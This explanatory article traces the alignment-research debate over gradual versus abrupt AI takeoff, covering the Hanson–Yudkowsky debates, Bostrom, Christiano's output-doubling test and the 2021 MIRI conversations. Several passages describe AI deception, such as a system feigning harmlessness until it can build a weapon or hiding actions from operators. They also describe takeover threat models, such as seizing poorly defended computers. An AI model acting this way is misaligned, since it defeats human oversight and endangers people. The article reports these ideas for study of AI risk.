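# The dispute over gradual or abrupt AI takeoff within alignment research, 2018–2021

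## What "takeoff" means and what alignment researchers believed before 2018

*Takeoff* means the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from having modest effects on the world to having overwhelming ones. Researchers use the term mostly in alignment research, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, including systems more capable than the people who build them. Much of the field's attention goes to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can, and to what would happen around the time someone builds it.

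Alignment researchers have long disagreed about whether takeoff will be gradual or abrupt. In a gradual takeoff, weaker AI systems transform the world before the most powerful ones exist. In an abrupt takeoff, AI matters fairly little until one system or project quickly becomes overwhelmingly powerful. The original texts mostly use "slow" or "soft" for gradual, and "fast", "hard" or "foom", which imitates the sound of an explosion, for abrupt. The best-known advocate of the abrupt view is Eliezer Yudkowsky, cofounder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In February 2018, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, and Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a small research group that studies the future of AI, argued against the abrupt view.

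### Four questions under one word

*Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (Barnett, 2020) lists about a dozen uses of the word "takeoff". When Barnett asked people who argued for a "slow" or "fast" takeoff to be specific, they would turn out to mean something quite unexpected. Much of the confusion comes from mixing up four questions: how fast change is once it starts, whether it breaks with the earlier trend, how soon it comes, and whether one actor ends up in control.

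The usual scale for takeoff speed comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It measures the time from the first roughly human-level system to a superintelligent one, meaning one far beyond the combined intellect of present-day humanity. Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if this takes minutes, hours or days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. Christiano later used "slow" for a takeoff in which world output (the total value of goods and services produced in a year) doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. A three-year passage from human-level AI to superintelligence is therefore moderate by Bostrom's definition but could easily be part of a slow takeoff by Christiano's. Bostrom's scale also starts at human-level AI, while Christiano cared mostly about the years before that.

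Whether progress breaks with its earlier trend is a separate question. Grace calls an advance a discontinuity when it pushes some measure of progress well above the level expected from past progress. She measures the size of a discontinuity by how many years of progress at the old rate it delivered at once. This definition doesn't depend on how steep the trend is, so progress can be continuous and still very fast.

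Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. It reaches about 8 after four years, 24 after five, 73 after six and 219 after seven. In the early years the only visible result is a paper in a minor journal reporting a better score on some test. In the seventh year the AI goes from well below the human average to far above any human, and society changes completely. On a logarithmic scale, its scores form a straight line throughout. Measured in points, however, the AI gains about 49 in the sixth year and 146 in the seventh, which is three years of progress at the sixth year's pace. Whether the seventh year counts as a jump therefore depends on which trend one extrapolates, and Grace's definition openly leaves that to judgment. Barnett notes the same difficulty in economic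 history. Technology advanced much faster between 1800 and 1900 than in the century before, so a forecaster who extended the older trend would have missed the industrial revolution.

When AGI will arrive is another separate question. Someone could expect it in ten years through gradual progress, or in a hundred years through a sudden jump. But the essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out that if weaker systems speed up AI research, human-level AI will arrive earlier than it would have without their help. If building AGI is equally difficult either way, a gradual takeoff therefore leaves less time before AGI.

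Some writers expect a single project to pull so far ahead that it gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take control of the world. Others expect AI capabilities to spread across many companies and countries that stay roughly level with one another.

The economist Robin Hanson, of George Mason University, thought the next great change in economic growth might have the world economy doubling every week to month, after a transition of a few years at most, which would be extremely fast. But Hanson did not expect one project to pull far ahead of the others, and AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records a later estimate that human-level AI was at least a century off. People often call Hanson's view "slow takeoff", a description Barnett objects to as inaccurate.

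### The intelligence explosion and the 2008 debate

The expectation of a rapid takeoff is older than alignment research. Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) lists Alan Turing among its early sources. In 1951, Turing thought that machines, once they had begun to think, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism for this in 1959 and named it the "intelligence explosion" in 1965.

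Good's argument, reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind. The argument concerns what follows once such a machine exists. It does not settle what the world looks like the year before, or whether the explosion takes a weekend or a decade. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* argues that Good's reasoning supplies a sufficient condition for very rapid growth, and that people who accept it can still disagree about everything that happens leading up to that growth.

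Yudkowsky developed the idea at MIRI, which began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. In late 2008, he and Hanson argued about it for several weeks on the blog Overcoming Bias, with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller. MIRI published the exchange as an e-book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). By Hanson's account, both thought that machine intelligence would have an almost unprecedented impact, that it would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that some people should already be working on how to make it friendly. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put this chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

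A 10% chance of such an event would justify a great deal of worry, but it is far from a confident forecast. The 10% figure was Hanson's reading of Yudkowsky and only a lower bound, so it is weak evidence of how sure Yudkowsky was.

Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to develop a set of tools that improve one another, keep the improvements to itself, and emerge only when it can dominate most industries. He asked whether anyone would invest. The nearest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. The team understood what was coming better than almost anyone, but it displaced nobody, lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson argued that useful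 tools need thousands of small insights, which usually build up in a large community of makers and users, so a small group with a few brilliant ideas does not get far ahead. He added that information leaks more easily than it once did. The first form of life seems to have eliminated every rival, while farming and industry left much smaller gaps between winners and losers.

Yudkowsky answered that economic history was the wrong guide because human brains had stayed much the same while knowledge accumulated, whereas an AI might be able to redesign itself. He thought its improvement would then probably either fizzle out or accelerate sharply, rather than proceed smoothly. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, added causes of a jump that did not require self-redesign. One was a sudden gain in computing power, for example if an AI took over poorly defended computers on the internet. Another was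 that hardware had advanced so far ahead of AI theory that the first correct design might run on very fast machines from the start.

Speed mattered less to Yudkowsky than the word "foom" suggests. Hanson summed up the scenario as an AI that grows from unimportant to world-conquering in roughly a week, and Yudkowsky did think great speed was likely. A processor running at two billion cycles per second performs about 10<sup>15</sup> steps in a week and about 10<sup>19</sup> in a century. The timescales people would call reasonable cover a narrow range in terms of processor steps, and Yudkowsky saw no reason for the process to fall within it. But his core argument depended on a threshold that one project would cross well before the others. It would still hold if the foom took two years, a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale, and some years of slower progress might come first.

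Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in 2011, live at the trading firm Jane Street. Hanson held that a mind owes most of its power to content, meaning many small pieces of knowledge and skill. Yudkowsky gave more weight to architecture, the mind's basic design, and thought one or two new insights about it might be enough. Hanson found it hard to believe that one insight could let a box in a basement outcompete the entire world. Yudkowsky asked to separate the question of whether the potential for such a powerful machine exists from the question of whether that potential is centralized in one place. Hanson readily granted that the potential exists. He also offered a case where a sudden jump was plausible, the scanning of a human brain to run as software. Such an emulation is useless until it is right, and then it works as well as a person and can run in many copies. If computing power is cheap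 by then, the first team to succeed immediately gains a large lead. The two therefore agreed that technology can have sharp thresholds but disagreed about whether ordinary AI software has one.

### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these ideas to a much larger audience. The Oxford Martin School's announcement (2014) described the book's central problem as how to arrange the starting conditions so that humanity survives an intelligence explosion. Bostrom replaced much of the vocabulary of the 2008 debate with the scale of durations described above, but kept the general picture. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one, and that if the leading projects did not collaborate beforehand, one of them would probably go through the transition alone and gain a decisive strategic advantage.

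The book's diagram of a takeoff assumes that capability rises at a fairly steady rate until the system reaches the human baseline, then turns sharply upward. This assumption later became important. The curve bends again at what Bostrom calls the crossover, where the system starts to do most of the work of improving itself. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* redraws the diagram with an extra curve that accelerates steadily before the human baseline, because AI that can help a little with research comes before AI that can help a lot. The two curves look nearly the same after the baseline, so the remaining dispute is about the period before it.

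It is hard to say how widely alignment researchers shared Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's picture before 2018. The same essay describes the discontinuous view as popular, but this is an impression that isn't based on a count.

### The people and the institutions

Nearly everyone in the dispute knew the others' work, and several had worked together. In an early statement of purpose, the Singularity Institute said it was trying to make the consequences of an intelligence explosion good, without claiming to know when one would occur. It also suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that would require new insight, not just faster computers. This view is close to Yudkowsky's side of the argument with Hanson, and it helps explain why people at MIRI took the possibility of a breakthrough by a small group so seriously.

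Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) mentions MIRI's plans for a reading group on the nearly finished draft of Bostrom's book. When the book came out, MIRI ran a public reading group on the forum LessWrong, led by Grace, whom the Kurzweil Library's *Superintelligence reading group* (2014) calls a MIRI research assistant. Christiano commented on Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), which opened discussion of the chapter on decisive strategic advantage. Grace and Christiano, who in 2018 were the two leading critics of the standard case for an abrupt takeoff, had thus already gone through it in MIRI's reading group.

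Grace and Christiano also started AI Impacts, which gathered evidence on questions that people had mostly settled by intuition. AXRP's *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (2021) describes surveys of AI researchers about when they expect superhuman AI, data on how quickly AI tends to progress, and work on weak points in the argument that AI could be catastrophic. Christiano's work was mostly technical, on methods for training AI systems to do what people want.

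### What hung on the answer

Researchers cared about the shape of takeoff because it affects what they should do beforehand. In a gradual takeoff, as Alexander describes it, people can see that something enormous is under way before the situation is desperate, and they have time to involve governments and test systems slightly below human level. In an abrupt takeoff, he explains, there is little warning, and conventional wisdom may still put transformative AI thirty years away when it arrives. Researchers then need to have safety methods ready in advance, without trial and error on anything comparable.

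Whether takeoff is gradual or abrupt affects which research is worth funding. If future dangerous systems are stronger versions of existing ones, researchers can look for failures in the weaker systems, fix them, and check whether the fixes still work on the next model. If a dangerous system arrives by a sudden leap, success with weaker systems may be no guide at all, and researchers must rely much more on theory. *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, which grew out of a 2019 MIRI summer programme, reports that Bostrom considered a slow takeoff reasonably safe for a similar reason, because humanity would have time to coordinate and solve the alignment problem.

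In an abrupt takeoff, whoever gets there first determines the outcome. That is frightening if they are careless, but a careful team could in principle do everything right without persuading anyone else. In a gradual takeoff, the outcome depends on competition among governments and large companies, which many people can influence but nobody can really control. Alexander concludes that the slower the takeoff one expects, the less one should work on getting every technical detail right ahead of time, and the more on being able to shape government and corporate policy.

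Smooth progress alone doesn't guarantee any of these benefits. People may get used to small changes spread over many years and never treat any of them as an alarm. If a smooth takeoff lasts only a year or two, they may see it clearly and still have no time to act. A short takeoff can also leave one project in control without any discontinuity, because when progress is that fast, a company that keeps its work secret for a few months could build a large lead.

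## Christiano's argument that progress would be gradual

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018), published on the blog The Sideways View on 24 February, set out the main case for a gradual takeoff. Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky on many points. He expected AI to make economic growth explosive eventually, partly because AI would help build better AI. He thought they disagreed mostly about the years before then, and about whether AGI would arrive in a world that weaker AI systems had already transformed or in one much like that of 2018.

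### A test in terms of world output

Christiano turned this into a prediction that world output will double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. He also expected an eight-year doubling to come before a two-year doubling.

Output that grows at a steady annual rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. At about 3% a year, roughly the world economy's recent rate, doubling takes 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%.

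Christiano chose output because he considered it a good indicator of AI's other effects, including large military advantages. He thought AI powerful enough to produce 100% growth would come after AI powerful enough to produce, say, 50%, probably by years rather than months or decades.

The table follows two imagined economies that both start with an output of 100.

| Year | Growth, economy A | Output, economy A | Growth, economy B | Output, economy B |
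|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 104 | 3% | 103 |
| 2 | 8% | 112 | 3% | 106 |
| 3 | 15% | 129 | 3% | 109 |
| 4 | 25% | 161 | 3% | 113 |
| 5 | 40% | 226 | 6% | 119 |
| 6 | 65% | 373 | 20% | 143 |
| 7 | 110% | 783 | 150% | 358 |

Economy A passes because its output more than doubles in four years, from 104 at the end of year 1 to 226 at the end of year 5, before it first doubles within a single year. Economy B fails because it grows by only 35% in total over the four years before its leap. AI may already be doing a lot in economy B by year 6, when growth reaches 20%, but the fast growth hasn't lasted long enough to pass.

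The four-year doubling must end before the one-year doubling starts. Otherwise the prediction would be true almost by definition, because in a growing economy any year in which output doubles is part of a four-year interval in which it at least doubles.

The test measures speed more than it measures jumps. An economy passes, for example, if its growth rate doubles every year, from 3% to 6%, 12%, 24%, 48% and 96%. It fails if its growth rate quadruples every year, from 3% to 12%, 48% and 192%, although that path is just as regular. So a world could fail Christiano's test without any discontinuity in Grace's sense, if the smooth trend were steep enough.

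Christiano had meant to set the threshold for an abrupt takeoff beyond any plausible historical precedent. A reader pointed out that AI Impacts had found two precedents in one set of estimates, both from around the time of the agricultural revolution. In each, output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. Christiano conceded the mistake, though he doubted the figures and suspected that later revisions would make the growth look less abrupt. He then said that an abrupt takeoff by his test would probably resemble the agricultural revolution sped up 10,000 times.

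### Two premises and the economics behind them

Christiano's basic argument has two premises. The first is that before anybody builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one, because it would be easier to build. The second is that this slightly worse AI would transform the world almost as much, with growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great. If both are true, the most powerful AI will arrive in a world that its predecessors have already changed. The same reasoning applies to those predecessors and to the systems before them, so gaps of months between successive systems could add up to a takeoff of years.

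Neither premise holds for everything people build. For example, a bridge that goes 95% of the way across a river is easier to build than a whole one, but useless. Christiano therefore needed a reason to think AI is different, and his reason was mostly economic.

To make their systems useful, AI developers trade some good properties against others, such as generality against speed or cost. If generality turns out to be extremely useful, they will accept a slow or expensive system to get it early. A reader summarized this argument as the claim that the best available combinations of properties will improve gradually, so no new system will suddenly be far better than everything before it. Christiano called the summary accurate. This argument is also the core of his answer to the comparison with human evolution, which did not select chimpanzees for being useful.

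Christiano expected investment to fill the remaining gaps. Suppose someone can raise a certain sum to train an AGI capable of taking over the world. Christiano argued that six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half that sum and train an AGI that could radically transform the world but not take it over, because the investor would collect six months of enormous profits. This argument requires half the money to buy roughly half the effect, or at least enough of it to make a fortune. Six months is also much shorter than four years, so the same incentive would have to operate several times before an economy could pass the test.

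In later comments, Christiano argued more generally that when something is obviously valuable, many people try to achieve it by whatever approaches they can think of. In fields with a lot of spending and impact, most progress is gradual by most measures, and he saw no good reason for AI to be an exception. A new approach usually starts out worse than the old one and needs work to catch up. In a small field, nobody may notice it until it has overtaken the old one, but in a big field people tend to invest heavily well before then. He thought this was true of solar power, digital computers, early cars and deep learning. Because both approaches improve continuously, observers can then estimate when the new one will overtake the old. A private project may still surprise people if it puts in twenty person-years of work before announcing anything, but Christiano thought that such surprises become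 smaller relative to a field as the field grows.

A critic objected that this depends on where one draws the boundary of a field. When the Wright brothers started work, few people were building heavier-than-air machines, but flight as a whole, including balloons and airships, was fairly crowded. After an abrupt takeoff, a defender of Christiano's theory could always say that the winning technique had been an uncrowded field of its own. The critic added that progress can be jumpy in practice even if it is smooth when averaged over all possible outcomes.

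Christiano replied that the objection would apply equally to rockets, semiconductors or cheaper energy. If small groups with new techniques often overtook everyone else at tasks that people care a lot about, the history of those technologies should show it. He thought such upsets happened sometimes but accounted for a small share of progress. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the theory can explain anything, because the frequency of upsets can be checked against history. But AI could still be one of the rare cases, which would be enough to make takeoff abrupt.

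Christiano acknowledged nuclear weapons as the biggest historical exception, but he thought somebody could have given excellent reasons in advance to expect that sudden leap. He wrote that the arguments for a leap in AI would have largely persuaded him if they had been anywhere near as strong. He went through the ones he knew, including a missing insight, a threshold of generality, fast deployment and self-improvement. To several of them he replied that a weaker version would come first, so that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself, for example, would come before one that is great at it.

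### Why a "slow" takeoff brings change sooner

Christiano called his scenario "slow takeoff" but insisted that it means AI has a larger impact on the world sooner. If two people agree on when superintelligent AI will arrive, the one who expects a gradual takeoff must expect more change in the years before that date, while the other expects those years to be fairly normal.

When Yudkowsky went through the essay in September 2021, he called this framing disingenuous. People who expect a gradual takeoff usually also expect large effects to come later, measured from the present. The date when superintelligence becomes reachable depends on what one believes about how AI improves, so the two sides do not share a fixed date. Yudkowsky said that a correct graph would show the "slow" line starting to rise a little before the "fast" line peaks, and peaking later.

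Christiano and Yudkowsky are both right, but about different comparisons. Christiano holds the arrival date of superintelligence fixed and looks backwards from it, while Yudkowsky starts from the present and lets the arrival date vary. Christiano's statement is therefore a useful correction for anyone who hears "slow takeoff" and assumes that little will happen for a long time, but it can't show that someone who expects a gradual takeoff should expect big changes within any particular number of years.

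Yudkowsky also rejected Christiano's description of the opposing view. Christiano had written that in an abrupt takeoff, growth accelerates from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky mainly expected growth to stay at about 5% until everyone suddenly died, with no 3,000% phase. He was willing to argue that no four-year doubling would come before the one-year doubling, provided that an AI consuming the solar system in a few days counted as the one-year doubling.

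Several readers who liked Christiano's argument disliked the term "slow takeoff." One said it suggests science fiction in which human-level robots have been around for decades and society has had plenty of time to adapt. Another had tended to hear it as reassurance that existing institutions would cope. Christiano meant neither, since he expected the process to take only a few years, during which policymakers would have some time to respond but could easily fail unless they had prepared.

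In *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, Alexander later made the same complaint, comparing takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but a bad place to ski. Some people have proposed "smooth" and "sharp" as replacements, but those words don't describe how long takeoff lasts. Suppose the first transformative AI takes 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> computing operations to train and superintelligence takes 10<sup>34</sup>, a little over three times as many. If training runs are growing quickly, the two are perhaps a year apart, even though progress is perfectly smooth.

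### How sure Christiano was

Christiano took the possibility of an abrupt takeoff seriously. In a later comment, he put the chance that output would double in one year without first doubling over four years at about 30%. He gave 10–20% to the more extreme kind of world that Yudkowsky had in mind. He was replying to a critic who had questioned his confidence, and said he had to give probabilities this low to many other strange futures, such as one with no explosive growth at all, or one in which a single power takes control and halts growth before output ever doubles in four years.

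*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts Christiano's probability of an abrupt takeoff at about one third and adds that he championed the gradual side only in relative terms. In 2022, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave his version of a gradual takeoff a 69% chance, down about 4% after his debate with Yudkowsky. They therefore agreed with Christiano almost exactly, so they also thought an abrupt takeoff was quite likely.

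When he posted the essay, Christiano also wrote, "I feel like I don't really understand the fast takeoff view." He suspected that his list omitted the most important intuitions behind that view or stated them badly, and he had written the essay partly to get somebody to explain them. One difficulty was that different people seemed to have wildly different reasons for expecting an abrupt takeoff. The essay therefore combines a case for gradual progress with replies to Christiano's own reconstruction of the opposing arguments. Those replies may miss what Yudkowsky believed, even if the case for gradual progress is sound.

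### Whether output is the right measure

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that people worried about AI should care about what he called the point of no return, rather than GDP. This is the time when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. It could come well before any disaster is visible, for example when a dangerous system finishes training.

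Advances in AI would cause both the point of no return and the acceleration of output, but possibly through different capabilities and with different delays, so anyone who expects the two to coincide needs to explain why. Kokotajlo thought the point of no return could easily come first. Persuasion tools might damage public reasoning so badly that people could no longer solve the problem. Destroying civilization may also be easier than making it grow faster. By his count, dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential), while none could noticeably accelerate world growth.

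Kokotajlo cited European colonialism as a historical precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. It was already fairly clear that they would dominate the world. Yet world output still seemed to be on the trend it had followed since antiquity, and its growth did not pick up much until around 1850. Christiano had once compared a gradual takeoff to the industrial revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo argued that, on this analogy, the decisive events could be over before growth noticeably changed.

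A commenter replied that growth was already unusual by 1700, especially in the leading countries. The population of the United Kingdom had been growing at about 0.14% a year. That rate doubles a population in 500 years and would have multiplied the world's population about 4,000 times between 5000 BC and AD 1000. Standard estimates put the actual increase at about 50 times. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries was a better measure than world output, and that the industrial revolution supported his case less than he had thought. He kept his main conclusion, which doesn't depend on the analogy.

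*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives two further reasons why Yudkowsky expected little warning from output. Regulation could keep useful AI off the market. Self-driving cars, for example, might be practical years before governments allow them everywhere. A deceptive AI might also hold back. Suppose its IQ is 200 and doubles every six months, and it needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity. Its best plan is to seem harmless for a year. In both cases, AI could improve smoothly with almost no effect on output.

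Economic history gives some support to the idea of a delay. The economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, summarizing research on technologies such as the steam engine, the electric dynamo and the computer, note that restructuring is costly and that output may even fall at first. When Christiano discussed the delay with Kokotajlo, he still expected output to accelerate before the point of no return. He argued that AI products would have much shorter development cycles than past products, so companies could deploy a system and profit from it in the months or years before a substantially better one appeared.

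Kokotajlo proposed defining a gradual takeoff by the conditions people hope it will bring before the point of no return: smaller AI failures to learn from, a variety of AI systems, widespread concern about the risk, many leading projects instead of a few, and a world already changing in strange ways. He described two scenarios in which this definition and Christiano's test give opposite results.

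In one scenario, companies take years to deploy new technology widely. Everybody is already alarmed about AI, there have been plenty of smaller failures, and many projects are competing when research accelerates so quickly that growth jumps from 3% to 300% a year. This fails Christiano's test for gradual takeoff, although people had nearly all the warning they could want. In the other scenario, a government takes over its country's major computing centres and builds a human-level AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AGI is clever enough to neutralize its opponents, but too expensive to transform the economy quickly. Christiano's test would count this takeoff as gradual because output takes four years to double, even though people lost control long before then.

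The scenarios show that the test can misclassify the cases that matter for safety, but not how often it would. Kokotajlo thought his conditions were probably correlated with the result of Christiano's test, though not very strongly. His definition is closer to what people need to know to plan, but he granted that it lacks precise criteria. Two forecasters could argue for years about whether the world had become strange enough to meet it. Christiano's test is much easier to check, but its result may come too late to be useful.

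Christiano later suggested looking at the revenue of general AI systems rather than total output, because total output would respond only close to the end under either view. On the gradual view, this revenue should reach tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive.

Tom Davidson, who built an economic model of takeoff, found a different way to avoid measuring it by output. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* measures how long AI takes to go from being able to easily automate a fifth of all cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. This measure depends on what AI could do, so slow regulators and cautious companies don't distort it. Assuming that AGI arrives by 2100, Davidson gave a 10% chance that the transition takes less than three months, 25% less than a year, 50% less than three years and 80% less than ten. He stressed that these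 numbers were not robust. He put a lot of weight on takeoffs too short for a four-year doubling of output to fit between his two milestones, even though his model describes what many people had been calling "slow takeoff".

### Christiano's warnings in 2026

By 2026, Christiano was warning about a very fast takeoff soon. That September, he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that he now saw a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". The reason was the automation of AI research. Once AI can do all of it, improvements in training and algorithms directly produce more and better automated researchers, who can then make further improvements. OpenAI had predicted that AI might be capable of this within 18 months. Christiano was extremely uncertain and thought it could easily take anywhere from several months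 to several years.

He gave more specific numbers in November. He saw a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He put the chance that AI would actually take over in that time at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He also gave a 50% chance that things end disastrously if companies press ahead as fast as they can (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). He wanted companies to pause further progress on algorithms until they could secure their models and research secrets.

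These warnings are compatible with the premise that weaker systems come first, but they fit much less well with the claim that those systems will already have transformed the economy. For a four-year doubling to be complete by November 2027, world output would have had to start growing at an average of 19% a year in late 2023, and it did not. If superintelligence arrives by then, it will arrive before the economic transformation that Christiano described in 2018. His test could still be met afterwards if a shortage of factories, energy or computer chips slowed growth enough that output doubled over four years before it doubled in one. But he cared about the test because he thought it would show what the world would look like when the most powerful AI appeared.

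Christiano had always allowed that takeoff might be abrupt, so a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year does not clearly reverse his view. The possibility that AI could improve very quickly inside data centres while the rest of the economy lags has become more prominent. Some researchers who consider this likely do not expect world economic growth to reach even 25% a year before AI far exceeds human ability.

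## Yudkowsky's reply and his argument for an abrupt change

Yudkowsky read *Takeoff speeds* when it came out in 2018, but he did not answer it at length until September 2021. He replied in a chat room, during a series of written conversations about AGI that ran from early September to late November between people from MIRI and researchers from other groups. Besides Yudkowsky and Christiano, the participants included Richard Ngo, who asked for the reply; Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress; the alignment researcher Rohin Shah; Carl Shulman; Nate Soares of MIRI; and Jaan Tallinn, a cofounder of Skype.

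Rob Bensinger of MIRI edited the transcripts and posted them as *2021 MIRI Conversations* between November 2021 and February 2022. MIRI describes them as "deliberately highly unedited and raw".

The takeoff exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano began on the afternoon of 14 September. Yudkowsky quoted the essay passage by passage and typed his reactions for about four and a half hours. Christiano joined later that evening, and they argued until after midnight. Yudkowsky admitted that he hadn't written his comments as calmly as one should in such arguments, because he was tired and had lost a lot of hope. The logs are therefore a good record of how both of them think, but many of the examples were improvised and need checking.

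### Ideas, abilities and effects

Christiano had argued that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would transform the world almost as much. Yudkowsky called this "a massively invalid reasoning step". In his view, it conflates a system's technology (its ideas and components), its cognitive ability, and its effect on the world. He argued that ability can jump while technology improves smoothly, and that effects can jump while ability improves smoothly.

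Yudkowsky argued that a precursor with 19 of the 20 important ideas in a later AI need not have 95% of the later system's intelligence, because the twentieth idea may be what makes the others work. He compared this to an AI system that starts working only after its builders learn about batch normalization, a technique that makes neural networks easier to train. He also thought that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, had broken the trend in its field with only a little new technology.

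An AI's effects can jump even when its ability grows only slightly. Suppose an AI can hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators. If it wants something they would object to, it should wait, because they would probably catch it. A slightly more capable AI, perhaps arriving only two hours later, can hide everything, so it has no such reason to wait and acts. A large gain in ability may also have almost no effect. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day hardly matters if trials and approval take most of the time.

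Yudkowsky added two further reasons for doubt: an AI might improve itself, and humans have had vastly more effect than chimpanzees even though their brains are mostly the same. He offered his scenarios as counterexamples, in which a precursor has 95% of the code but nowhere near 95% of the effect, and stressed that he was not forecasting any particular one.

The counterexamples show that smooth progress in ideas does not guarantee smooth progress in effects, but they don't show how often effects jump. Christiano also did not rest his case on shared ideas. He told Yudkowsky that he had no strong view about whether earlier systems would contain 90% of the technology. He claimed that whatever the world-ending system does, earlier systems could already do practically the same thing, only more slowly or less well. He argued that if one AI could improve itself to overwhelming power in a day, then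 years earlier there would have been one that could do it in a month, and it would have got there first.

Christiano also accepted that finding a missing trick can suddenly make an AI project work. He thought this happens all the time to individual projects, but rarely to the best system in a field, because its builders have already found the easy improvements. He and Yudkowsky therefore disagreed about whether the best systems' abilities, and then their effects, grow in large steps.

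### The pile, the Flyer, Amazon and Bitcoin

Yudkowsky supported his objection with examples from the history of technology, including the first nuclear pile to sustain a chain reaction, at the University of Chicago. An hour before it did so, the pile could almost sustain one. People had built earlier nuclear systems, but these produced little net power. He argued that one can always find such precursors in hindsight, but that they are of very little help in predicting what comes next.

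When the pile crossed its sharp threshold in December 1942, it ran at about half a watt. Building reactors that produced plutonium in quantity took about two more years and a vast industrial effort. The example shows that physics can have a sharp threshold, but also that crossing one need not have a large immediate effect.

Yudkowsky made a similar point about the Wright Flyer, noting that the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not aircraft that flew 80% slower. In a later conversation with Yudkowsky and Christiano, Cotra explained why this didn't trouble Christiano. He expected continuity in measures that many people are trying to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile, but not in ones that almost nobody pursues, such as the height a machine can fly. On his view, the first flight should have had little effect on travel, and any large effect should have come only after a lot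 of investment.

That is what happened. The Flyer's longest flight on 17 December 1903 covered 852 feet in 59 seconds. The first scheduled passenger service by aeroplane began in 1914, and most long-distance travellers used trains and ships for decades afterwards. The technical jump was also smaller than Yudkowsky's description suggests, since Samuel Langley's unpiloted, steam-powered model had flown more than half a mile in 1896.

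Yudkowsky replied that anyone can fit the Wright Flyer into a grand story about travel afterwards, but people at the time could not have used that story to predict it. He said that earlier machines didn't fly, and then one day one did. Bensinger added that some technologies have cruder prototypes than others, and that the first AGI could be poor by the standards of later AGI and still be far more capable than anything before it. That is possible, but the Flyer had no sudden effect, so the case that AGI will have one has to rest on facts about AGI.

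Yudkowsky also asked where the earlier company was that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has 10% of Amazon's market value. Book Stacks Unlimited sold books online before Amazon did, and hardly anybody remembers it. This supports Yudkowsky's point that one company can win nearly everything even when its rivals have similar ideas, which matters a great deal if the prize is control of the world. But it isn't evidence that the change happens quickly. Amazon opened in 1995, made its first annual profit in 2003, and changed shopping over about two decades.

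Yudkowsky asked whether anybody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of the ideas and 10% as many transactions. Nobody had, but Bitcoin itself did very little at first. It started in January 2009, the first well-known purchase with it was two pizzas in May 2010, and the total value of all bitcoins first reached a billion dollars in 2013. Its value rose greatly while its basic design stayed much the same, so Yudkowsky is right that ideas are a poor guide to effects. But the growth took years, and anyone interested could watch it happen.

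None of the four historical examples had an overwhelming effect as soon as it worked, so they are better evidence against predicting effects by counting ideas than for an abrupt takeoff. An AI might have such an effect because, unlike an aeroplane or a bookshop, it could copy or improve itself, but that is a separate argument, which the examples do little to support.

### Why world output would stay on trend

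Yudkowsky expected world output to grow at about its usual rate until AI killed everyone. He argued that output tends to stay on trend because producing something usually takes many steps, so speeding up one often just leaves people waiting for the next. An AGI that could build its own advanced technology would break the trend because it wouldn't have to wait for anybody.

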